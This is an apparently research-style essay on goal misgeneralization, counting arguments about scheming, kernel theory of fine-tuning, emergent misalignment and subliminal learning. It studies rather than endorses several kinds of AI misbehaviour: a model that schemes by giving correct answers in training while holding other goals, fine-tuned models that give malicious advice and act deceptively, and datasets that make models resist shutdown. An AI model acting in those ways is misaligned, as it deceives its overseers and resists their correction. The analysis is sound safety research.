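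Belrose and Pope are right about functions, since every kernel in the earlier examples gives some functions far more weight than others. But the new problems in the addition test came from the same distribution as the training problems, and the CoinRun agent passes that kind of test too. Its goal goes wrong only when a shift separates two cues that had always agreed, so we can't tell which cue it follows from its success on problems like those in training. Belrose and Pope also cite a finding that performance on familiar data usually predicts performance on rather different test sets. This is better evidence, though CoinRun is an exception.

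Critics such as Evan Hubinger reply that the counting argument should count the programs, or the settings of a network's parameters, that produce each behavior, rather than functions. Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long. A general rule takes 100 bits and leaves 900 that can be anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement it. A table of the training answers takes 600 bits, which leaves 2⁴⁰⁰ programs, counting every way they might behave on new inputs. The rule therefore has 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many programs as the table. Counted this way, simple behavior is common, and the argument no longer predicts that networks fail to learn. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis provide some support for this picture, arguing that the map from a network's parameters to its function favors simple functions.

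The corrected count still leaves the question about goals open. A commenter on the essay argues that "pursue whatever goal these bits happen to encode" is a shorter specification than a particular goal such as helpfulness, so the simplest systems could still have arbitrary goals. If such a system also understands that it is in training, it will give the right answers whatever its goal is, and the training data can't correct it. The commenter accepts that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it to some degree, and that such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents. The argument therefore depends on whether training first produces a system that can scheme, which experiments with simple game agents can't show.

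For a fixed kernel, we can calculate how much the number of alternatives matters. If we extend the example to one intended cue of scale 3 and n unintended cues of scale 1, all of which agree in training, the intended cue supplies 9/(9 + n) of the output. We then assume that the unintended cues take independent random signs off distribution.

| Number of unintended cues | Share of the intended cue | Typical size of the others' combined effect |
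|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 91 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With nine unintended cues, the intended one supplies only half of the output but still usually decides its sign, because the others mostly cancel. With 91, it supplies only 9%, and the others overrule it about 15% of the time. So numbers do matter, but each alternative counts according to its squared scale, and many weak alternatives that disagree with one another are less dangerous than a single strong one. (A kernel method blends its cues. A system that commits to one goal would not benefit from this cancellation.)

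### When the simplest goal is the wrong one

If training favors simple goals, the number of complicated ones matters less, but the simplest goal may not be the intended one. "Move right" is simpler than "find the coin" for a network that sees only pixels, and the agent learned to move right. The lowest-degree rule for logical functions failed in the same way, by replacing a product of two bits with a single bit.

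CoinRun also provides evidence for the other side. Another commenter points out that a vast number of strange policies would fit the 2% of levels with a randomly placed coin and still ignore the coin elsewhere, yet the agent learned none of them. Once the data ruled out the simplest wrong goal, the intended goal was apparently the next simplest. This is encouraging for goals as concrete as collecting a coin, where the intended goal involves only one more visible object than the wrong one. It is much less clear that being honest is the next simplest goal for a network after seeming honest.

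A later post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), traces the disagreement to an old puzzle in probability, Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and pick a chord of the circle at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is

- 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle,
- 1/2 if we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord at right angles to it there,
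- 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle.

All three methods spread probability evenly over something. Similarly, the share of harmful goals depends on whether one spreads probability over goals, programs or parameters. A reader objected that kind goals would be rare in nearly any such space. The post's author answered that this objection counts spaces instead of goals, and offered an analogy from biology. Most conceivable DNA that would build an animal as clever as a mouse would build one without legs, yet evolution readily produced legs. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works.

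The paradox disappears once someone specifies how to draw the chord. For networks, the random initial weights and the training procedure specify how to draw a function, and in the kernel regime they give an exact probability distribution over functions. So the question of which outputs are likely has a right answer, at least in principle. To turn this into a distribution over goals, we still have to say what each goal implies on every input.

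### Smooth values, sudden choices

Belrose and Pope also argue that spectral bias, a preference for smooth functions, makes scheming unlikely, because a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer under test.

But smooth estimates can produce abrupt changes in action. Suppose an agent always takes the action with the higher estimated value, and the estimates for two actions are 0.5 + 0.01x and 0.5 − 0.01x, where x is some property of the situation. When x goes from −0.001 to 0.001, each estimate changes by only 0.00002, but the agent switches from one action to the other. A small training update can also change which action the agent takes. If it raises the first estimate by 0.0001, the choice flips for every x between −0.005 and 0.

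Two things limit this objection. Many agents, including those in CoinRun, assign probabilities to their actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one, so a tiny change in the scores barely changes what they usually do. And if two actions really are almost equally good, switching between them does almost no harm. A switch does serious harm only when the estimate for at least one of the actions is badly wrong, which is most likely off distribution. Even a single harmful choice can then matter a great deal, because it takes the agent into situations that the other choice would have avoided.

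The smoothness argument is stronger for subtle signs, at least with a fixed kernel. A cue with a tenth of its rival's scale supplies about 1% of the output, far too little to reverse the agent's behavior. But a network that learns features can amplify a faint cue that is useful for any part of its task, and then a change in the input that a person would barely notice may greatly change the network's internal representation. Adversarial images show that ordinary training leaves networks sensitive to differences that people can't see. The smoothness prior is therefore a modest reason to doubt that networks will act on subtle signs, and it does not support a figure as low as 0.1%.

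## Fine-tuned language models: how a narrow change spreads

Fine-tuning can change a language model's behavior far outside the subject of the new examples. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a training dataset about business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and that this was discovered only after release.

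The off-distribution inputs here are questions on subjects that the fine-tuning examples don't cover. Most are unfamiliar only relative to fine-tuning, because pretraining prepared the model for them. This differs from the case where a model gives default answers because it lacks the knowledge.

### A kernel taken from the pretrained network

A fixed kernel fails on modular addition because it can't learn features. Fine-tuning, however, starts from a network that already has useful features, and it usually changes the weights only a little. Both facts make the linear approximation more plausible, in which the empirical NTK is computed at the pretrained weights and held fixed.

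In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this on 14 classification tasks with RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in blanks in text. They turned each task into a blank to fill, so the model classified a review by completing a phrase such as "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with kernel regression. The table gives accuracy on some of the tasks with 64 training examples per class.

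| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| News topic (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |

They counted the kernel as matching fine-tuning if it reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance, which it did on 12 of the 14 tasks. Similar performance doesn't prove that fine-tuning works like kernel regression, so they also checked whether the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight tasks consistently passed. Recovering half of the improvement is a lenient standard, so "kernel regime" describes these eight only loosely.

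When Malladi and colleagues replaced the fill-in-the-blank prompt with a new output layer, the kernel fell up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap had been 3 points. They proved that very wide networks stay in the kernel regime if the prompt lets the pretrained network nearly solve the task before fine-tuning, because the errors are then small and the weights hardly need to move.

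They blame the failures on poor prompts. The prompt for TREC was only a colon, and the one for SNLI produced ungrammatical sentences. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results, and it doesn't fit all of them. The pretrained model was already much better than chance on SNLI, where the kernel failed, and close to chance on RTE, another sentence-pair task, where the kernel succeeded.

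Malladi and colleagues also analyzed *LoRA*, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. In the kernel regime, LoRA leaves the kernel almost unchanged if the two matrices are not too thin. This matters because many experiments on how changes spread use LoRA.

All these accuracies were measured on new examples of the task the model trained on, so they support the kernel only near the fine-tuning data. Unrelated questions would be a much harder test.

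### What one update does to another answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend the calculation that defined the NTK to models that output probabilities. If the model takes a small step of size η on question x′ with answer y′, the log-probabilities of its answers to another question x change by approximately

−η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′, y′).

G is the error on the training question x′, which is the model's probability for each answer minus the probability assigned by the label. K is the empirical NTK, which is now a matrix because each possible answer has its own score and gradient. It turns the error on x′ into changes in the scores on x. A then turns these into changes in log-probabilities by subtracting their average, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

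Suppose the only answers are yes and no, the model gives yes a probability of 20% on the training question, and the label is yes. Then G is −0.8 for yes and 0.8 for no. If K multiplies by 0.5 and η is 0.1, the score for yes on the other question rises by 0.04 and the score for no falls by 0.04. If yes had a probability of 10% on that question, its log-probability rises by 0.072 and its probability rises to about 10.7%. If K were zero, nothing on the other question would change.

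A text has many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the full formula adds up their contributions. The formula describes a single training step, using the kernel at that step. To extend it to a whole training run, Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, which is a weaker assumption than a constant kernel.

One study fine-tuned models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of many responses. Rephrased versions of the correct answer first became more probable, although the models never trained on them, and then became less probable. Random strings of words became less probable throughout. The correct answer to one training question also became more probable as an answer to other questions, which may explain why some fine-tuned models answer a question with facts that belong to a different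 one.

### How preference training can drain good answers

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It often lowers the probability of both answers.

Ren and Sutherland trace this to training against the rejected answer. Gradient descent lowers that answer's score and raises every other score in proportion to its current probability, so nearly all the increase goes to the answers that were already most probable. The table shows one such step, of size 1, applied directly to the scores.

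| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The model's favorite | 90% | 95.6% |
| A good alternative | 9% | 4.3% |
| The rejected answer | 1% | 0.2% |

The good alternative loses half of its probability even though no training example includes it. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*. The effect is worst when the rejected answer was already improbable, as it often is when people or another model wrote it.

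DPO also pushes the preferred answer up. If both answers were single tokens, the changes to all the other scores would cancel, and the preferred answer would gain probability. Longer answers differ in the text that precedes each token, so these changes no longer cancel. The calculation shows how a good answer can lose probability, but not how much it will lose in a real training run.

The experiments agree with the theory. During eight epochs of DPO, nearly all the tracked responses became less probable, while the log-probability of the tokens the model rated most likely rose from −113 to −63. As a remedy, the theory suggested training on both the preferred and the rejected answers before starting DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer improbable. When the resulting model was compared with the standard method after four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its responses 69% of the time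 and Claude 60%. Training a model on bad answers first seems strange, so the remedy's success is good evidence for the theory. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the framework to a reinforcement learning method, with a score meant to identify harmful tokens before each update.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered a more alarming kind of spread, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on questions unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the data as 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

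Neither the secure-code control nor the control with insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes produced the effect. The educational control is more informative for a kernel account because it shows that similarity between pieces of code can't explain the effect. The gradient has to depend on whether writing the code betrays the user or helps them.

Harmful content may not be the whole cause, though. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Further training can also erode what a model learned in earlier safety training.

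The effect is less common than the first reports suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were generally more affected. Models learned the target task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance.

This order can fit a kernel account, even though one update shifts both kinds of answer at once, because equal shifts in score can become visible at different times. Suppose the insecure answer starts with a score 2 below that of its safe alternative, and a harmful answer to an unrelated question starts 7 below its own.

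| Shift in the score difference | Insecure code | Harmful answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 88% | 5% |
| 7 | 99% | 50% |

If fine-tuning stopped at a shift of 4, the model would have most of the task performance and show little harm, even though its scores had moved equally far on both questions.

What counts as misalignment also depends on how it is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviors changed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to minor properties of the data. For example, a difference in response length accounted for most of the almost immediate improvement that a misaligned model seemed to show after a few good examples.

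### Why the broad change is the easier one

A model could learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why models don't usually learn this narrow solution. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice instead of code. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't prevent this, even when only a sixth of the examples were bad.

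To get a narrow solution, they had to penalize every change in the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. They could then compare the two solutions:

- The broad solution reached a lower training loss with a smaller change to the weights.
- Random noise added to the weights damaged the narrow solution more.
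- When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the broad one.

A preference for small norm predicts the smaller change. Suppose one direction in weight space makes answers worse on every subject, another makes them worse only in medicine, and their scales are 3 and 1, like those of the game agent's two cues. The general direction then supplies 90% of the change on medical questions, so answers on other subjects change 90% as much as those in medicine.

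The rest matches kernel theory less closely, because kernel regression chooses among functions that fit equally well, and here the broad solution also fitted better. A commenter on the post suggests that a narrow model has to spread its probability across different answers whenever it is even slightly unclear whether a question is medical (jaw pain could be medical or dental), which raises its cross-entropy loss. Another commenter points out that an extra penalty should raise the training loss anyway, so the difference in loss is weak evidence by itself.

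The return to the broad solution is more informative, but a preference for small norm doesn't fully explain it. Kernel regression adds the smallest correction to its starting function that fits the data, so a model that already fitted the medical examples perfectly would stay narrow. The narrow model must still have had some loss, and the broad change was evidently the easiest way to reduce it.

None of this explains why a single direction makes so many kinds of answer worse. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour* confirms that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets moves the weights in similar directions. Kernel theory takes these directions as given by the pretrained network and explains little about how pretraining produced them.

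Turner and colleagues saw an abrupt transition when they trained LoRA adapters, but not when they trained a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. They suspect the transition comes from learning several components together. Multiplying learned components can have this effect. If two numbers both start at 0.01 and their product has to reach 1, gradient descent on the squared error brings the product to 1% of its target at time 2.3, 50% at 4.6 and 99% at 6.9. A single number starting from zero would reach 50% at time 0.7. (LoRA usually starts with only one of its two matrices at zero, so this example exaggerates the delay.) The abrupt transition may therefore be due more to the adapter's structure than to misalignment itself.

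### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that have no visible connection to the content of the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported one example, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, generates lists of numbers or other data with no mention of the trait. A "student" model trained on these data acquires the trait.

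Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the case where teacher and student start from the same weights. The argument is short. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about ∇f(x)·d. One gradient step on the squared error moves the student's weights by

η (∇f(x)·d) ∇f(x).

The inner product of this step with d is η(∇f(x)·d)², which can't be negative. So whatever x is about, the student's first step never points away from the teacher, and it points partly toward the teacher unless d has no effect on the output at x. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that this guarantee is local. Later steps can go in other directions once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point.

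A student can also move toward the teacher's weights while its output moves away from the teacher's on some inputs. Take the model w₁ + w₂x, starting from zero, and a teacher that has changed only its slope, so that its output is x. A student trained on the teacher's output at x = 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5x. At x = 10, the student's output rises from 0 to 5.5, closer to the teacher's 10. But at x = −0.5, it rises from 0 to 0.25, further from the teacher's −0.5.

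In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between independently initialized models, which suggested that a shared starting point was necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied initialization, training data, size and architecture one at a time and still found transfer between models. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. This is compatible with a kernel account, since the student only needs gradients that link the numbers to the trait in roughly the way the teacher's do. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) develops an explanation along these lines.

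### Predicting the spread before training

The one-step formula suggests a way to forecast the effect of a training example without fine-tuning. The method compares the gradient of the loss on that example with the gradient of the loss on a harmful answer to an unrelated question, both at the original weights. If the gradients point the same way, a step on the example makes the harmful answer more probable.

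Reddy and colleagues ran essentially this test, using compressed gradients, on Betley and colleagues' data. They measured how often a random insecure example resembled the harmful answers more than a random secure one did. Chance alone would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.431 | 0.865 |

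After fine-tuning, the gradients connect the insecure code to the harmful answers, clearly in one model and weakly in the other. Before fine-tuning, when a forecast would have been useful, they show almost no connection. The harmful answers also came from the fine-tuned models, so computing even the left column required knowing what to look for.

The change between the columns is evidence that relative influence does not stay stable in this case. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) assumes that it does stay stable in its theory of how safety training erodes. Earlier work had checked this assumption over short training runs, but it may fail over the longer runs that cause emergent misalignment.

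Gradient similarity worked better on a less specific task. Reddy and colleagues used a small model without special fine-tuning to compare 939,343 ordinary training examples with a set of unsafe responses, then removed the most similar 20%. The table shows how often models trained on the data complied with harmful requests under a standard attack.

| Model | All data | 20% removed by a language model judge | 20% removed by gradient similarity |
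|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

This is prediction in the full sense, because the examples were chosen before the training they affected. But the developers already knew which danger they wanted to reduce. Before fine-tuning a model on insecure code, nobody would have known to test it for malicious advice.

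Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict many side effects at once. They trained a separate model on each of 49 values, including values from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. Comparing descriptions of the values hardly predicted the results, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best methods based on the model's internal activations, recorded before training, reached 0.45. Such predictions are useful for choosing what to test, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

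A kernel is symmetric, so other things being equal, training on honesty should affect kindness about as much as training on kindness affects honesty. Liu and colleagues calculated from their data that a perfect symmetric predictor would reach a correlation of about 0.89, so asymmetry in the effects is not the main reason current methods fall short.

Forecasts can also predict the direction of a change correctly but misjudge its size. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a method that looks for hidden signals in the data predicted that a model would express a preference for pandas 23.2% of the time after training, but the actual rate was 63.4%. Methods that searched the text for keywords or related meanings predicted no effect.

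Some apparent forecasts still require data from the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to explain 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned a model's answers were afterwards. They fitted the relation using scores from fine-tuned models, so it predicts which other questions will get poorly aligned answers, but not whether a new dataset is dangerous. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that the spread is predictable from the original model's representations. However, neither a general misalignment direction nor a simple distance measure predicted how paraphrasing a prompt or adding random tokens would change the result.

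In the largest test so far, which doesn't use kernels, Ye and colleagues automatically searched for training sets that look ordinary but have surprising side effects. They found 6,575 of them for eight behaviors, including resisting shutdown and recommending drunk driving. They then asked machine learning researchers and language models to read some of the data and name a behavior it would cause.

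| Forecaster | Named any behavior the data caused | Named the behavior the search had targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Machine learning researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The scores in the middle column overstate everyone's forecasting skill. About 67% of these datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly better than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also often gave that answer when it missed the target. The last column is a better measure, and the language model clearly beat the researchers there too. The search was designed to favor datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so forecasts for ordinary data should be easier.

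Most of these effects depend more on the data than on the particular model. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion. But for some datasets, the effect did not recur when they repeated the fine-tuning, and no one can predict from the data alone which runs will fail to produce it.
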